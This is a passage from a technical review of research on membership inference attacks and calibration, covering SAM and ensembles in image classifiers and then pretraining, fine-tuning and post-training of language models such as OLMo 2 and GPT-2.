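Tan and colleagues ran a more recent check with five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ensembling raised the accuracy of SGD networks from 89.2% to 90.9% and cut ECE from 0.058 to 0.018. With SAM, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.2% and cut ECE from 0.032 to 0.011. SAM and ensembling each improved calibration on familiar data, and combining them improved it further.

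The same experiment included house numbers and corrupted photographs, but the scores reported for them are AUCs for OOD detection. For house numbers, the AUC rose from 0.84 for one SGD network to 0.86 for an ensemble of five. These results show only that the networks' outputs made unfamiliar images easier to flag, although Tan and colleagues describe such results as better generalisation to out-of-distribution data. Most of the evidence that ensembles improve accuracy and calibration under shift still comes from the 2019 experiments.

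### Leakage and robustness on different networks

None of these studies measured leakage and robustness on the same networks:

| Study | Networks | Membership tests | Calibration, familiar data | OOD accuracy | Calibration under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly wide residual and fully connected | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Residual networks, vision transformers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
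| Schapiro and Zhao | Small convolutional and fully connected | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet-20, DenseNet and others | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ovadia and colleagues | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The studies' setups match most closely for ensembles. Rezaei and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues both trained sets of ten 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, though with separate training procedures. The SAM studies differ more in their networks and in $\rho$, which can affect both calibration and leakage.

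Each effect appeared in several network designs, so a network trained with SAM, or an ensemble, would probably show both more leakage and better calibration. To test this directly, one could run LiRA on a set of networks and measure the same networks' accuracy and ECE on corrupted images. Varying $\rho$ or the number of networks in the ensemble could also show whether the settings that cause the most leakage improve predictions the most.

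## Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge corpus, usually going through each document about once. They then fine-tune it on much smaller collections, often in several passes. For a chat assistant, this second stage includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and usually training that favours answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

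Here a member is a document in the training data, and a document's loss is the average cross-entropy over its tokens.

### Why one pass leaves little signal

In pretraining, each document contributes to one update among many thousands, and later updates partly overwrite its effect. The model also has limited room to store details. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room in bits. They compare the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that the trained model gives to a text with the probability $p(x)$ from a reference model that stands for general knowledge of language:

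$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\big(\hat{p}(x),\, p(x)\big)}{p(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a text a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-90}$, the trained model has memorised 10 bits of it. This differs from Feldman's memorisation score, which depends only on whether a predicted label is right.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can memorise by training small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Memorisation grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that averages about 0.002 bits per token, or two bits for a document of 1,000 tokens.

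They also fitted a curve that predicts how well a loss threshold identifies members, measured by F1, which combines precision with the share of members caught. The predicted F1 falls from 1 towards 0.5, which is guessing, as the ratio of training data to model capacity grows. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, which would make attacks easier on larger datasets, but their predictions follow the version described here.) The table shows a test of the curve on a model with 1.56 billion parameters. The last column assumes 64 tokens per training text, as in their smaller experiments.

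| Training texts | Predicted score | Measured score | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 | 7.0 |

Morris and colleagues note that current models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the curve predicts a score of 0.5. The curve describes one simple test on an average text, so it doesn't rule out better tests or unusually exposed documents.

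### Weak and strong tests on pretrained models

The best-known early result fits this prediction. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. Attacks on other models improved when those models had made more passes over the training data, which supports the explanation that one pass leaves little trace.

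Duan and colleagues also point out that member and non-member texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 39.3% of those in non-member arXiv papers. A model may therefore have learned much of a document without training on it.

None of the five attacks compared the target with models trained with and without each document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, running the likelihood ratio attack at a much larger scale than before. They used 128 reference models for each attack and trained on 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass. The models carried a modest membership signal, with AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 for models of 10 million to about a billion parameters and no steady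 trend by size.

Repeating training data made the signal stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten passes over the full dataset raised the AUC for another model from 0.573 to 0.797.

Recognising a training document is also much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even for the most exposed of these, an attacker who prompted the model with the first 50 tokens would need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the next 50.

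Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, test whether commercial models that return only text were trained on a given document. They give a model the start of the document, sample several continuations and measure how much these overlap with the real one. They conclude that GPT-4o resists this test better than earlier OpenAI models. But a model can retain a trace of a document without reproducing it. Several of their test sets also compare older texts with newer ones, so the scores may partly reflect when the texts were written.

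### One exposure to one document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest measurement of a single exposure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Mid-training is a short stage at the end of pretraining, here 50 billion tokens after an initial 4 trillion. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, which served as an almost exact comparison.

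In 4,832 pairs of documents the model had not seen, one exposure to the inserted document raised its typical per-token probability by about 2% more than its partner's. With the exact comparison model, the AUC was 0.767. A single threshold for all documents caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Without any comparison model, every test had an AUC within 0.07 of chance, so those tests missed most of the signal.

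The main difficulty was that training the model on some arXiv papers also made unseen arXiv papers more probable. Their log-probability rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that came from training on a particular paper. Learning about a kind of text can therefore be mistaken for memorising one example of it, unless the unseen documents used for comparison are of the same kind.

With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of the short question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition again raised the share caught. For arXiv papers, it rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each.

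The average trace in this experiment, 0.032 bits per token, can't be typical of everything the model read. Across 4 trillion tokens it would add up to about 130 billion bits, roughly 35 times the capacity Morris and colleagues estimate for a billion parameters. Most earlier documents must have left a much weaker trace. Banaei and colleagues directly observed traces fading. Documents inserted early in mid-training had kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

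### Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack

Fine-tuning uses less data and often repeats it. The attacker may also have the pretrained model, which makes a very good reference because it differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, exploit this with an attack called EZ-MIA. It works as follows:

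1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one.
2. Keep only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, compute how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token.
4. Divide the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases, and answer "member" if the result is above a threshold.

If the changes at five such positions are +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The attack ignores positions where the model predicts the correct token, because both models usually give that token a high probability whether or not the text was in the training data.

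EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of members of the training set at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack, when tested on GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned for three passes over Wikipedia text. Ilić and colleagues attacked the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text, so this much leakage can occur before further training starts to worsen predictions on new text.

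EZ-MIA's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, it identified 82.6% of training examples when fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

A second attack, LT-MIA, learns what to look for. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026), the team fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text, which gave them as many labelled members and non-members as they needed. They described each token by 154 numbers, mostly comparisons between the fine-tuned and pretrained models, and trained a small network to recognise members from these. All ten models were transformers, the standard design for language models. The team then tested the attack on new transformers and on three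 models that process text in other ways:

| Measure | New transformers | Mamba | RWKV-4 | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, loss threshold | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| AUC, EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| AUC, LT-MIA | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |
| Members LT-MIA caught at 0.1% false positives | 17.1% | 24.0% | 29.2% | 16.6% |

The attack transferred to architectures it wasn't trained on, so the trace of fine-tuning doesn't seem specific to one architecture. The amount of leakage, however, depends on more than the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining uses the same loss and leaves only a weak signal after one pass, and LoRA removed nearly all the leakage that EZ-MIA could detect in GPT-2. The paper calls this leakage intrinsic to training with cross-entropy, which is therefore too strong as a claim about how much a model leaks.

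### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration means the same for next tokens as for labels, with the actual next token as the correct label. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option. Confidence is harder to measure for an open question because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. One solution is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten samples mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

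Pretrained models are often well calibrated in both senses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that they are calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answer immediately, even with a billion parameters or fewer. They become underconfident when they reason step by step first. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also reports that the pretrained version of Llama 2 is well calibrated.

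Carrell and colleagues' image experiments suggest a reason. The network they trained on new images in every epoch stayed calibrated on test images. A language model that sees each document once is similarly trained on practically fresh data, so low leakage and good calibration can both come from not repeating data.

Post-training tends to worsen a language model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicted that training a model to maximise a reward would make it overconfident, and found that post-trained models were overconfident.

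A model can become overconfident without memorising its training data. Suppose that, for one type of question, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and a model gives each answer at those rates. It is calibrated, and its sampled answers are right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If training rewards only correct answers, the best policy is to answer A every time. Accuracy rises to 60%, but confidence measured by sampling rises to 100%, so the calibration error goes from 0 to 0.40. The model could learn this policy without seeing any question twice.

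Some of the measured harm may come from the way people question these models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, where replies often open with words like "Certainly". That makes it hard to separate the effects of the training and the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

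Instruction tuning does not have to harm calibration this much. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing could reduce calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. Label smoothing made training examples easier to identify in Hintersdorf and colleagues' image classifiers, so it would be worth testing whether it does the same in language models.

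### Does the same stage harm calibration and expose members?

Banaei and colleagues help answer this for documents seen before post-training. They put both the model with the inserted documents and the comparison model through the full official post-training of OLMo 2, and repeated the membership test after each step. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

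| After | Average effect remaining | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference training | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

Most of the trace survived, but overall the earlier documents became slightly harder to tell from unseen ones. If this post-training harmed calibration, as such training usually does, the model became less calibrated even as it treated these documents and unseen ones more alike.

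*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, using members from each training stage and closely matched non-members. The best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. School-style mathematics problems were by far the easiest to recognise. Without them, the better attacks averaged 0.57 on pretraining data, 0.61 on mid-training data and 0.55 on post-training data, so post-training data were no easier to recognise than data from the earlier stages.

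However, these attacks did not use the model from before post-training as a reference, which EZ-MIA's results show can make attacks much more effective. EZ-MIA mostly targeted models fine-tuned on ordinary text such as news articles, not chat assistants. Instruction tuning may therefore still both expose its training examples and harm calibration, but neither set of experiments establishes this.

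OLMo 2 7B comes closest to having both kinds of evidence for the same model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) included a preference-trained version as one of four test models because it was notably poorly calibrated. In Shi and colleagues' tests of the instruction-tuned 7B model, the attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best reached 0.67. If the versions are comparable, the model is badly calibrated and its training data are fairly hard to recognise with those attacks.

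### Reworded questions and changed rules

Distribution shift is harder to define for a model trained on much of the web. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* treats the instruction data as the familiar distribution and the benchmark questions as the shifted one. On that view, most measurements of calibration after instruction tuning are made under shift and don't measure how well calibrated the model is on new examples from the same distribution as its instruction data.

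Rewording a question is a milder shift, since the right answer stays the same. *Mapping from Meaning* asked Llama 2 the same questions in different words and measured how much of the variation in its answers came from the wording. That share was consistently larger for the chat version than for the pretrained one. The paper suggests that post-training may cause a kind of overfitting to particular phrasings, but it did not test whether the chat model's training examples could be told apart from unseen ones.

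The word "memorise" is particularly confusing in this area. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with reinforcement learning. In the title, "memorizes" means that a model fails when the rules of its task change, for instance when the picture cards in an arithmetic game take new values. It doesn't mean that a membership test can identify the model's training examples.

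A model could fail in this way without any membership signal. Suppose it trains on millions of different card deals, each seen once, in which a king always counts as 10. It may do equally well on new deals under that rule, so a test based on its answers would find no difference between training deals and new ones. But it would get the sums wrong if a king counted as 13, perhaps just as confidently as before. Another model could retain clear traces of particular deals and still apply the new rule correctly. None of the studies discussed here measured membership, calibration and accuracy under a changed rule on the same model, which is necessary to tell these cases apart.
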